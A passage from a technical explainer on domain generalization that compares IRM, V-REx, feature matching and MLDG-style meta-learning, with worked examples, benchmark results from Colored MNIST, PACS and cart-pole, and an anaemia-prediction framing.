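For common losses, this means that the expected label given the features, E[Y|Φ(X)], is the same wherever the populations share feature values. The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it requires solving a separate training problem for each population. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

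minimize over Φ: Σᵢ [Rᵢ(Φ) + λ (∂Rᵢ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²]

Φ now produces the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in population i, the derivative is not zero and the penalty is positive. The penalty therefore detects predictions that are too confident or not confident enough in any population.

V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, compares only the average losses. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*:

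minimize over f: Σᵢ Rᵢ(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, R_M(f))

With β = 0, this is pooled training with equal weight for each population. A large β makes the losses nearly equal, even if the model does worse in the populations where it did best. The reasoning is that differences between the source populations show how populations vary, and a new population may differ in the same ways but by more. A model whose loss is the same across the sources should then be less sensitive to larger changes of the same kind.

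V-REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift. If P(Y|X) is already constant, the raw record satisfies IRM's condition and its penalty gives no guidance, whereas V-REx still pushes a model of limited capacity to improve where its loss is high. But V-REx cannot tell whether a population's loss is high because the model has learned it badly or because its labels are noisy. If one country's blood tests are unreliable, no model can reach a low loss there, and V-REx may equalize the losses by making predictions worse everywhere else. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did poorly on synthetic tasks with this kind of noise, while IRM succeeded.

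### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to show when invariance helps. It is built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to predict a binary label, which starts as 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9. The researchers flip each label with a probability of 25%, so the shape of a digit agrees with its label only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green to match the label, with a different error rate in each domain.

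| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 75% | 80% |
| Second training domain | 75% | 90% |
| Test domain | 75% | 10% |

In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape agrees 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If an image's shape points to label 1 and its colour points to label 0, the odds of label 1 against label 0 are 0.75 × 0.15 to 0.25 × 0.85, so label 1 has a probability of 35%. A model trained on the pooled data therefore learns to follow the colour. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, so the odds for the same image are 0.75 × 0.9 to 0.25 × 0.1, and label 1 has a probability of 96%.

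The two training domains contain enough information to avoid this mistake. A model that relies on colour has an error rate of 20% in one and 10% in the other, and V-REx penalizes this difference. The right level of confidence in colour also differs between the domains, and IRM penalizes that difference. Shape gives an error rate of 25% and the same level of confidence in both. The pooled network scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9% respectively, and V-REx 71.5% and 68.7%. A network given only grayscale images scored 73.0% in the test domain, near the 75% ceiling.

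These scores depend on information that a developer would not have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by performance in the test domain, which makes its score an oracle result for model selection. Krueger and colleagues reused the same settings for V-REx. When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with a squared loss, IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than pooled training. But the network chosen by its results in the training domains did worse in the test domain than a model that always outputs zero. Colored MNIST therefore shows that two populations can contain the information needed to reject a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that a developer without target data can extract that information.

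Even when researchers try many settings, few may work. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of the task in which the frequency of certain classes, digits or shades also differed between the training domains. They tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did so in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the variant.

### What feature matching discards

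If anaemia is more common in one country than in another, any features that reveal anaemia will have different distributions in the two countries. Methods that match P(Φ(X)) across countries penalize this difference and so push the model to discard information it needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of children are anaemic in one source country and 60% in another. Perfect matching forces the classifier to label the same share of children anaemic in both. The error rate in each country is at least the gap between that share and the country's true rate. The two gaps add up to at least 40 percentage points, so the average error rate across the two countries is at least 20%, even if the records would allow perfect diagnosis.

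Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example from domain adaptation, in which half of the source cases and 90% of the target cases are positive. They say that accuracy in the target can be at most 20%, but this appears to be a mistake. A classifier that makes no errors on the source will label half of the target cases positive, and it can be right about that half and about the 10% that are negative, for a total of 60%. Even 60% is far worse than what training on the source alone achieves, since in their example that classifier loses no accuracy in the target.

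Class-conditional matching removes this problem but assumes that cases within a class are alike in every population. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives a counterexample. One way to picture it is a measuring device with a different offset in each country. Each record contains the device's reading and the offset, and the label is positive if the true value (the reading minus the offset) is zero or more.

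| | Offset | True values, negative cases | True values, positive cases | Readings, negative cases | Readings, positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Second source | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Target | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

The readings have the same distribution within each class in both sources, so they pass the class-conditional test. A threshold of 1.5 on the readings classifies every source case correctly, but in the target it misses three quarters of the positive cases, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. Subtracting the offset would recover the true values and give 100% accuracy in the sources and the target. However, the true values fail the test because positive cases are more extreme in the first source than in the second.

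IRM and V-REx do not solve this example either. The threshold on the readings makes no errors in either source, so its losses are equal and its relation to the label is constant, and both methods accept it. They also accept the correct solution, which class-conditional matching rules out. The labels in the two sources do not favour either solution, so a developer would have to know what an offset is to choose the correct one.

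Mahajan and colleagues respond by matching individual objects instead of whole classes. Two inputs that share the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from different angles, should get the same representation. On a synthetic task with one stable and one unstable feature, pooled training reached 57.6% accuracy in the target domain, and six matching methods, including CORAL, MMD, DANN and their class-conditional forms, ranged from 53.0% to 64.7%. Object matching reached 77.8%, but the researchers formed its pairs using the value of the stable feature, which the other methods had to discover. When the pairs are unknown, an algorithm can try to infer them, and theirs recovered more than half of the true matches on rotated images of digits and clothing. The approach suits images that developers can alter themselves, but it is harder to apply across countries because few children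 have clinic records from two of them.

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) give two conditions that a model must meet to be right in every population. Its features must keep all the information about the causes of the label, and it must be optimal in each source population. Matching can violate both. With few source populations, a developer also cannot check whether the remaining features are the invariant ones. Vuong and colleagues propose aligning features within subspaces to lose less information, and argue that ensembles, which combine several networks, help for the same reason.

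### How many populations IRM needs

IRM removes an unstable feature only if the source populations differ enough to expose it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many populations this takes in a simple model. Each record mixes stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, with d unstable features, whose averages for positive and negative cases depend on the population. If the mixing is linear and the data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d source populations, but relies on unstable features when there are d or fewer.

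The reason is a matter of counting equations. Let μᵢ be the vector of averages of the unstable features for positive cases in population i, and σᵢ² their variance. One can look for a weighted combination p of these features that satisfies

p · μᵢ = σᵢ² c for every source population i

with the same constant c throughout. For such a combination the best classifier is identical in all the source populations, so it meets IRM's constraint. There are M equations and d unknowns, so a solution generally exists whenever M is no greater than d. With six countries, six unstable features are enough. The combination also carries information about the label, which lowers the training loss, so IRM prefers it to the truly invariant predictor. In a seventh country the equation has no reason to hold.

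Rosenfeld and colleagues show that adding training populations may not help when the model is nonlinear. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features on nearly all the training data and behaves like pooled training everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero because almost no training records fall in the region where it behaves like pooled training. But almost all the records of a sufficiently different population fall there. Similar proofs cover V-REx and related methods. The proofs show that bad solutions exist and that the objective hardly penalizes them, but they don't establish how often training a real network leads to one.

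Kamath and colleagues found a separate fault in IRMv1, using a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two binary inputs, shape and colour. The solution that satisfies IRMv1's penalty exactly relies on colour more than pooled training does, although shape is the better clue in both training domains. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. When colour agreement falls to 10%, this solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for pooled training and 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM.

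This happens because the penalty measures only whether rescaling all predictions together would help. In the first domain, on a scale from −1 to 1, the predictor outputs 0.96 where shape and colour agree, but the correct value is 0.95. Where they disagree, it outputs 0.29, but the correct value is 0.38. It is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and these errors cancel in both domains. Adding more domains does not change this as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training, so it did less harm than in theory but no longer had a benefit.

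Requiring exact invariance can also fail when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues describe a case with three training domains in which the linear form of IRM found the right predictor. When they changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, the only predictor that still satisfied the constraints was one that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty is less sensitive to such noise than a strict one, but there is no established way to choose its size without target data.

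Defenders of invariance can answer some of this criticism. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear IRM may need many populations, but said that two were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues give some theoretical support for this. They show that if the inputs take finitely many values and populations vary smoothly along a few parameters, almost any two distinct populations determine which predictors are invariant across all the populations. The result applies to the ideal form of IRM with unlimited data. For continuous inputs, the theorem requires a continuous range of source populations, which no developer has.

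Others have changed IRM's objective. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a counterpart to IRM that swaps the roles of prediction and label, so that the average prediction for each true label is the same in every population. On two variants of Colored MNIST, its test losses were 0.64 and 0.29. The better of two ways of optimizing IRMv1 had losses of 0.69 and 0.47. The other had a loss of 0.69 on both, the same as a model that gives every label a probability of 50%. However, the counterpart's condition resembles class-conditional matching, and the device with offsets also satisfies it.

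### When unstable features can be removed

More recent theory focuses less on the number of populations and more on how they differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model in which a parameter γ measures how much the unstable features shift between source populations. If these features have the same relation to the label in every source, no amount of data can reveal that they are unstable. If the relation differs, and every unstable direction varies, the number of records needed per population is proportional to 1/(Mγ²), where M is the number of populations. Halving the differences between populations therefore quadruples the data requirement, while halving the number of populations only doubles it, so two very different countries can be more useful than several similar ones. The number of populations still matters, because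 the paper's condition for guaranteeing that every unstable direction varies requires at least one more population than there are unstable dimensions, in line with Rosenfeld and colleagues.

In a synthetic test, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that an algorithm correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many records raised that share from 70% to 100%. On a modified Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy also rose with diversity, from 61% with none to 84% with high diversity. Pooled training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. IRM was 7 points ahead of pooled training even when the training domains contained no differences for it to use, which suggests that part of its advantage came from something other than invariance.

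Zhou and colleagues also show that finding a stable feature may take too much computation even when the data contain enough information to identify it. They construct cases in which an exhaustive search over all candidate features would find the stable one from a manageable amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume to be computationally hard. This is a worst-case result that depends on that assumption. Fast methods work when only a few features are stable, or when the unstable features' correlations with the label change noticeably between populations. A developer can check the second condition by computing each feature's correlation with the label in every source population. If none of these correlations varies much, collecting data from a population that differs more from the others is likely to help more than a new training objective.

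### When stable features are worth using

A developer who knows which features cause the outcome may still do better using other features. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) give an example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* with three classifiers, two source populations and one target population.

| Classifier uses | Error in first source | Error in second source | Error in target |
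|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A classifier that uses only the causes is wrong 20% of the time in all three populations, because the causes leave out an unmeasured influence on the label. The effect reflects that influence and is produced in the same way in each population. In medicine, a symptom that a disease causes in the same way everywhere may be a better predictor than the known risk factors. The source data alone do not guarantee that a symptom will remain stable in the target, so relying on one requires knowledge of the disease. Where that knowledge is incomplete, Jalaldoust and colleagues use the source data and a diagram of assumed causes to calculate how badly a given classifier could do in the target.

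A few labelled records from the target population are sometimes enough to choose between candidate feature sets. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem, which goes beyond domain generalization because it allows target labels. A developer has plenty of source data and a list of feature sets that might be invariant, and fits a linear model to each. With n labelled target records, an algorithm can reliably identify the best model if that model's expected loss in the target is lower than the others' by roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by n. If the margin is smaller, no algorithm can reliably do so, even with unlimited source data. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, because models that use unstable features then fail badly. Causal knowledge is therefore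 most useful when the target differs greatly from the sources, while for similar populations a small sample may not be enough to identify the best model.

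## MLDG: meta-learning that simulates a new population

Invariance methods start from a guess about what stays the same across populations, and a wrong guess can make a model worse. Meta-learning methods for domain generalization don't require this guess. They prepare a model for an unfamiliar population by simulating that situation during training. Leave-one-domain-out testing holds out a population only to evaluate a finished model, whereas meta-learning includes the loss on held-out populations in the objective it minimizes at every training step.

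Li and colleagues introduced this approach as MLDG, short for meta-learning domain generalization. It assumes that the target will differ from the sources in roughly the way the sources differ from one another.

### Preparing for a few examples, or for none

MLDG adapts an idea from few-shot learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed MAML, an algorithm that looks for good starting weights. A developer who later has a handful of examples of a new task should be able to reach a good model from those weights in one or a few steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure of moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If Lᵢ is the loss on training task i, Lᵢ′ its gradient, θ the weights and α the size of a step, the objective is:

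minimize over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α Lᵢ′(θ))

MAML takes a trial step on a few examples of each task, measures the resulting loss on other examples of that task, and changes the starting weights to reduce that loss. On a benchmark that gives a network one labelled picture of each of five new classes, MAML classified 48.7% of further pictures correctly, compared with 28.9% for ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

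MAML's starting weights need not perform well before the extra step. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) illustrates this with tasks in which a network predicts sine waves of random height and phase, a different wave for each task. These waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on the pooled tasks learns to predict zero. A network trained with MAML also predicts roughly zero at first, but it fits a new wave closely after brief training on a few points from that wave. In domain generalization, the developer has no points from the new wave and would have to deploy the network while it still predicts roughly zero.

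MLDG takes the trial step on one group of populations and measures the loss on a different group, whereas MAML uses the same task for both. After training, the developer deploys θ itself, without taking a further step.

### The algorithm

Suppose a developer has anaemia records from six countries and wants a model for a seventh. MLDG repeats the following steps until the loss stops falling.

1. Divide the six countries into meta-train populations, say four of them, and two meta-test populations, which play the part of the new country. The division changes from step to step.
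2. Compute F(θ), the average loss on a batch of records from the four meta-train countries, and its gradient F′(θ).
3. Take a trial step on those countries alone: θ′ = θ − αF′(θ).
4. Compute G(θ′), the average loss of the changed model on a batch from the two meta-test countries.
5. Discard θ′, return to θ, and make the real update, a step of size γ that lowers F(θ) + βG(θ′).

Written out in full, the objective is:

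minimize over θ: F(θ) + βG(θ − αF′(θ))

The number β sets how much the simulated test counts. F and G each count every country in their group equally. The method adds no parameters to the model and works with any model that gradient descent can train. This made it more practical than the best earlier method on the benchmark that Li and colleagues used. That earlier method needed about 2 gigabytes of memory per source population and could not handle more than five populations on the graphics processors of the time.

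If α is zero, the trial step disappears and the objective becomes F(θ) + βG(θ). With β = 1 and random divisions, this objective is pooled training with equal weight for each population. Any advantage of MLDG over such training must come from the trial step, so α = 0 is a useful control.

The simulation also differs from real deployment because the model learns from the countries that stand in for the new population. A country that serves as the new population at one step is used for meta-training at another. Even as the meta-test country, it is excluded only from the trial step and still affects the update through G. After a few hundred steps the model has learned from all six countries, so a low value of G does not estimate the loss in a country whose records had no influence on the model.

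### What the objective rewards

A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats G as a straight line over the short distance of the trial step, shows how MLDG differs from pooled training:

G(θ − αF′(θ)) ≈ G(θ) − αG′(θ)·F′(θ)

Substituting this into the objective gives:

F(θ) + βG(θ) − βα F′(θ)·G′(θ)

The first two terms are the losses that pooled training would minimize. The third contains the dot product of the two gradients, the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when a step that lowers the loss in the meta-train populations also lowers it in the meta-test populations, and negative when such a step raises it. Because this term is subtracted, minimizing the MLDG objective favors weights at which the dot product is large. Li and colleagues interpret this as favoring solutions reached by improving both groups of populations together, whereas pooled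 training may concentrate on whichever population is easiest to improve.

In the earlier example, a diet poor in iron predicts anaemia everywhere, but the mother's language predicts it only in some countries. More weight on diet lowers the loss in both the meta-train and meta-test countries, which adds a positive amount to the dot product. More weight on language may lower the loss in the meta-train countries but raise it in the meta-test countries, which adds a negative amount. On this reading, simulating a change of population penalizes shortcuts without anyone having to identify them.

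The price is a second derivative. The trial step depends on θ through F′, so by the chain rule the gradient of the simulated test loss is:

(I − αF″(θ)) G′(θ′)

F″ is the Hessian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the gradient changes with each weight, and I is the identity matrix. Where F curves steeply, the trial step partly undoes any change to a weight. The change then has less effect on the test loss, so the factor in front of G′ shrinks the gradient for that weight.

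For a network with a million weights, the Hessian would have a trillion entries. Software never builds it, and instead computes the product of the Hessian and a single vector with one more backward pass through the network. Finn and colleagues found that leaving out this pass made MAML's network computation about a third faster and lowered accuracy only from 48.7% to 48.1% on the benchmark with one picture per class. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, still name the computation required for second derivatives as one of the two main problems of methods that align gradients.

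Nichol and colleagues worked out what the shortcut loses in MAML, and the same algebra applies to MLDG. The gradient of the dot product F′·G′ has two parts, F″G′ and G″F′. Evaluating G′ at θ′ instead of θ brings in G″F′ without computing a second derivative, so the shortcut loses only F″G′. The two parts are equal on average over many random divisions, so the shortcut keeps half of the alignment term.

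Finn and colleagues suggest that the shortcut reduces performance so little because second derivatives in networks of this type may mostly be close to zero. If that were the whole explanation, it would be a problem for the alignment reading, because both parts of the alignment gradient consist of second derivatives. If all of these were near zero, MLDG would be almost the same as pooled training.

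### A model with two weights

A small invented example shows where the alignment reading can mislead. A model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and there are two source populations with these losses:

F = ½(w₁ − 1)² + 2(w₂ − 1)²
G = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ + 1)²

Both losses are lowest at w₁ = 1, so w₁ represents the weight on a feature that has the same relation to the label in both populations, such as diet. The best value of w₂ is 1 in one population and −1 in the other, so w₂ represents the weight on a feature whose relation to the label reverses. The loss F is four times as steep in w₂ as G is.

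Let α = 0.1 and β = 1, and start at w₁ = w₂ = 0. The gradients are F′ = (−1, −4) and G′ = (−1, 1). A trial step on F moves the weights to (0.1, 0.4) and lowers F from 2.5 to 1.125, but raises G from 1.0 to 1.385. The dot product of the gradients is 1 − 4 = −3, so the Taylor form predicts a rise of 0.3, and the curvature of G accounts for the remaining 0.085. Unlike pooled training, MLDG explicitly accounts for this conflict, and the example so far fits the alignment reading.

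MLDG nevertheless ends up relying more on w₂ than pooled training does. The table shows the weights each method converges to when each population is treated as the new one half the time. All the methods reach w₁ = 1.

| Training method | Final w₂ | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.60 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| MLDG without the second derivative | 0.65 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| MLDG | 0.71 | 0.17 | 1.46 |

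The gradients point in opposite directions at both w₂ = 0.60 and w₂ = 0.71, so MLDG has not aligned them any better. The dot product still rises, from −2.56 to −1.97, because it depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. Moving w₂ towards 1 shortens F's gradient from 1.60 to 1.15 and lengthens G's only from 1.60 to 1.71. This lowers the loss for F and raises it for G, although pooled training already favoured F because its loss is steeper.

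The gradients' lengths matter for w₁ too. Its contribution to the dot product is (w₁ − 1)², which grows with the distance from the value that suits both populations. Large gradients that agree raise the dot product more than small ones, so the alignment term slightly slows progress on w₁, even though the populations agree on it. With α above 0.625, the Taylor form of the objective in this example has no minimum, and w₂ and the dot product can grow together without limit. MLDG's actual objective cannot decrease without limit because it is a sum of losses that are never negative. Methods that maximize the dot product directly do face this risk. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) normalized the dot product in training to keep the gradients from exploding.

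This toy example shows that a larger dot product need not mean a model treats populations more evenly. That limits the alignment reading, but it doesn't establish how well MLDG works. If the two losses were equally steep, MLDG and pooled training would settle at the same point. Real networks have millions of weights, and many settings of them fit the source data about equally well, so a mild preference among those settings could matter in a way that it can't here. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of later methods, arguing that matching gradients does not by itself keep a model near the midpoint of the weights that suit each population best.

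Li and colleagues were aware that the dot product mixes direction and length, and they tested a variant, MLDG-GC, that uses the cosine alone:

minimize over θ: F(θ) + βG(θ) − βα F′(θ)·G′(θ) / (‖F′(θ)‖ ‖G′(θ)‖)

In the example with two weights, this variant settles at w₂ = 0.60, the same as pooled training. Another variant, MLDG-GN, starts from the idea that a model which has learned the meta-train populations well should need no further change for the meta-test ones, so the gradient there should be close to zero:

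minimize over θ: F(θ) + β‖G′(θ − αF′(θ))‖²

A gradient can also be close to zero where the loss is high but flat, so this objective makes sense only near a good solution. Li and colleagues therefore began optimizing it from a model already trained on the pooled data.

### Nine synthetic populations

The simplest of the original experiments uses nine artificial domains, each with two classes of points separated by a different distortion of the same diagonal line. Li and colleagues trained a small network on eight domains and held out the ninth. Pooled training produced a boundary that bent away from the diagonal in one corner, while MLDG and both variants produced nearly straight lines.

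The experiment shows the intended behaviour, but Li and colleagues report it with pictures of the boundaries and give no accuracies. The domains also suit the method unusually well, because they all share one rule and each deviates from it in its own way. A developer doesn't know whether human populations have this structure.

### PACS

The main test used PACS, a collection of 9,991 pictures named for its four styles, which are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each picture shows a dog, an elephant, a giraffe, a guitar, a horse, a house or a person. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled it from existing image collections and Google Images because they found the earlier benchmarks too easy. One of these, VLCS, used four collections of ordinary photographs as its domains. When a network moved from familiar to unfamiliar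 domains, its accuracy fell on average by 10.0 points in VLCS and 20.2 points in PACS. On VLCS, a network that was modern for its time, trained on pooled data, had also beaten every earlier domain generalization method, with 72.0% accuracy against 68.6% for the best of them.

For the MLDG experiments, the same researchers used AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further on three styles and tested it on the fourth.

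| Held-out style | Pooled training | MLDG with α = 0 | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 64.91% | 64.37% | 66.23% |
| Cartoon | 64.28% | 65.39% | 66.88% |
| Photo | 86.67% | 86.67% | 88.00% |
| Sketch | 53.08% | 55.29% | 58.96% |
| Average | 67.24% | 67.93% | 70.01% |

MLDG beat pooled training on every style, by 2.8 points on average. Most of the gain disappeared without the trial step, which is good evidence that the simulation produced it, rather than some other detail of the training procedure. Applying MLDG only to the network's last layers gave 68.89%, so about 1.1 points of the gain came from letting it change the earlier layers, which extract visual features.

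The results have no error bars, and more than half of the total gain comes from sketches. The pooled baseline gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, because Li and colleagues had also reported it in 2017 for the same network and pictures. Its average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 67.05%, but the accuracies for single styles differed by 1.0 to 1.6 points between the two papers. Different settings may explain part of this. MLDG's gains on paintings and photos, both about 1.3 points, are no larger than these differences, but its gains on cartoons and especially on sketches are larger.

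MLDG had the best average of the methods compared, but the strongest earlier method, from the 2017 paper, did better on two styles, cartoons and photos, and averaged 69.21%. The comparison left out uDICA, a version of Muandet and colleagues' method, which had averaged 68.00% in 2017, more than pooled training but less than MLDG.

The two variants did worse than MLDG, with the cosine version averaging 68.43% and the gradient-norm version 67.48%. The cosine version may have fallen short simply because its alignment term was too small. Li and colleagues set α to 0.0005 for MLDG. If they kept that value for the variant, the term could never exceed 0.0005, since a cosine is at most 1, and the variant would be close to having no alignment term. Its accuracy is only half a point above that of the run with α = 0. Otherwise, the lower accuracy would suggest that agreement in direction, which is all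 the cosine version measures, is not what makes MLDG work.

An independent attempt to repeat the PACS result was inconclusive because it used a different model. Bob, Wouter and Mats (2020), in *MLDG reproduction*, reran an early version of the released code, which trains a small network on features extracted beforehand instead of training the whole of AlexNet. MLDG averaged 63.7% over three runs and pooled training 61.2%. The gap is close to the original one, but both figures are well below those first published, and on cartoons MLDG was 3.7 points worse than pooled training. In later standardized comparisons with stronger networks, MLDG no longer has an advantage on PACS. Wang and colleagues (2025) list 84.9% for MLDG and 85.5% for pooled training.

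### Cart-pole and mountain car

Li and colleagues also applied MLDG to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here, each domain is a version of the same game with different physics. In cart-pole, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns one point for each time step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The domains differed in pole length in one experiment, and in both pole length and cart mass in another. In each experiment, the program trained on six versions, four as meta-train and two as meta-test domains, and then played three new versions. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with different random choices of versions.

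| Average score on new versions | Pole length varies | Length and mass vary |
|---|---|---|
| One random source | 134 | 98 |
| Pooled training | 97 | 144 |
| MLDG | 165 | 171 |
| Cosine variant | 130 | 148 |
| Gradient-norm variant | 175 | 165 |

These gains are much larger than on PACS. When only the length varied, pooled training did worse than training on a single version picked at random, and its results varied widely, with a reported spread of 73 points around an average of 97. Part of MLDG's lead in that experiment is therefore due to a weak baseline. In the other experiment, pooled training was stable and MLDG still led it by 27 points.

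In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two mountains to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The domains differed in mountain height. On new mountains, MLDG and pooled training each failed in 5% of games. When they succeeded, MLDG took 126 steps on average and pooled training took 141. An older method, which separates what is common to all domains from what is specific to each, was slightly faster than MLDG at 124 steps but failed in 8% of games. The cosine variant never failed but took 312 steps, and the gradient-norm variant failed every time.

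The gradient-norm variant was the best method in one experiment and useless in another. The cosine variant came second to MLDG on PACS but trailed it by 23 to 36 points in cart-pole. Of the three, only plain MLDG did well in every experiment. A developer without target data would have had no obvious way to choose between these forms of the objective in advance.

Some differences between human populations are more like the differences between versions of the cart-pole game than those between kinds of pictures. The program observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, but not the pole's length. The same observation may therefore call for a different push in two versions of the game, just as the same clinic record can mean a different risk of anaemia where malaria is common. MLDG found a single policy that worked fairly well for all the lengths. Li and colleagues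 point out that if the program could observe the length, it could adjust its policy accordingly, using methods that already existed.

### From image styles to human populations

PACS remains a common benchmark for domain generalization, so it matters what success on it implies for generalizing across countries or demographic groups. Li and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "a dog is a dog" whether it appears in a photo, a cartoon, a painting or a sketch. The correct label never depends on the style, so there is almost no concept shift, and one classifier can in principle be right in all four domains. People, for example, can recognize a giraffe in a sketch.

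This is often false between human populations. As with the weight w₂ in the example above, there may be no value that suits both populations, and then a better training procedure can only produce a different compromise. Good results on PACS don't show how a method handles such cases. PACS tests whether a model can recognize the same thing when it looks different, which is closer to the problem of recognizing a skin disease that looks different on darker skin, or a word in an unfamiliar accent.

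The changes in PACS are also far more visible than most differences between clinics. A sketch has no colour or texture, so a network that relies on either will fail noticeably, and simulating a change of style during training can expose this. Records from two countries may look much alike but differ in how often a given record goes with anaemia. The test with photos as the held-out style is also easier than it appears, because AlexNet had already learned from a large number of photographs before the experiment began. This probably helps to explain why all the methods scored so much higher on photos.

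With four styles, one is held out for the final test and three remain for training. If one of those three at a time serves as the simulated new domain, there are only three different simulations, which the algorithm repeats over tens of thousands of steps. In *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, a survey of such methods, Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) name a lack of variety among the training tasks as one of the main obstacles, and warn that models may still perform poorly if the new domain is very different from all of them. Six countries allow more simulations than three styles, since there are 15 ways to choose two of them as the simulated target, but every simulation draws on the same six countries. If malaria is rare in all six, no simulation prepares the model for a country where it is common.

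## Meta-learning methods since MLDG

MLDG's only signal of what will carry over to new populations is the loss on the held-out ones. The number of source populations limits how many population changes it can simulate, and its exact update requires second derivatives. Most later methods keep the split into meta-train and meta-test populations and try to fix one of these weaknesses. A recent method also addresses differences in how common each class is, which MLDG does not treat separately.

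### Learning what to penalize

Developers often add a regularizer to the training loss, meaning a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. MetaReg, which Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa proposed in 2018, learns from the source populations how strongly to penalize each weight. One version of the penalty is:

R(θ) = Σₖ φₖ |θₖ|

A particle physics paper, *Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers* (2021), describes the procedure. The algorithm takes a few trial steps on the meta-train populations with the penalty included, measures the loss G on the meta-test populations without it, and adjusts the strengths φ to lower G. With a single trial step of size α, the adjustment is:

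φₖ ← φₖ + ηα · sign(θₖ) · ∂G/∂θₖ

Here η is the step size for φ. The penalty on a weight grows if moving that weight towards zero would lower the loss in the meta-test populations. In the anaemia example, the penalty on the weight for the mother's language would grow whenever relying on the language makes predictions worse in the meta-test countries. The developer then keeps the feature extractor and trains a new classifier with the learned penalty.

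MetaReg needs one extra parameter for every weight it penalizes, so applying it to a whole network would double the number of parameters. In practice it covers only the classifier and leaves the feature extractor alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, learn a penalty on the features instead. A small network h, the critic, takes the features of a batch of records and returns a number that serves as an extra loss. To train the critic, the algorithm compares two trial updates of the feature extractor:

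θ_old = θ − αF′(θ)
θ_new = θ_old − αh′(θ)

Training adjusts the critic's weights to minimize tanh[G(θ_new) − G(θ_old)], which is low when the extra loss has helped in the meta-test populations. The tanh function limits the influence of any single large difference. The real update of the feature extractor then uses F′ + h′. Because the penalty depends only on features, the method also works when the new population has different labels, such as another set of diagnoses. In that case, the developer needs labelled target records to train a classifier.

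### Arranging the classes in feature space

Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*, object that MLDG's loss depends only on the predicted class probabilities and gives little direct guidance about features. Their method, MASF, takes the same trial step as MLDG and then computes two further losses with the changed weights θ′:

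θ ← θ − η · gradient of [F(θ) + β₁ L_global(θ′) + β₂ L_local(θ′)]

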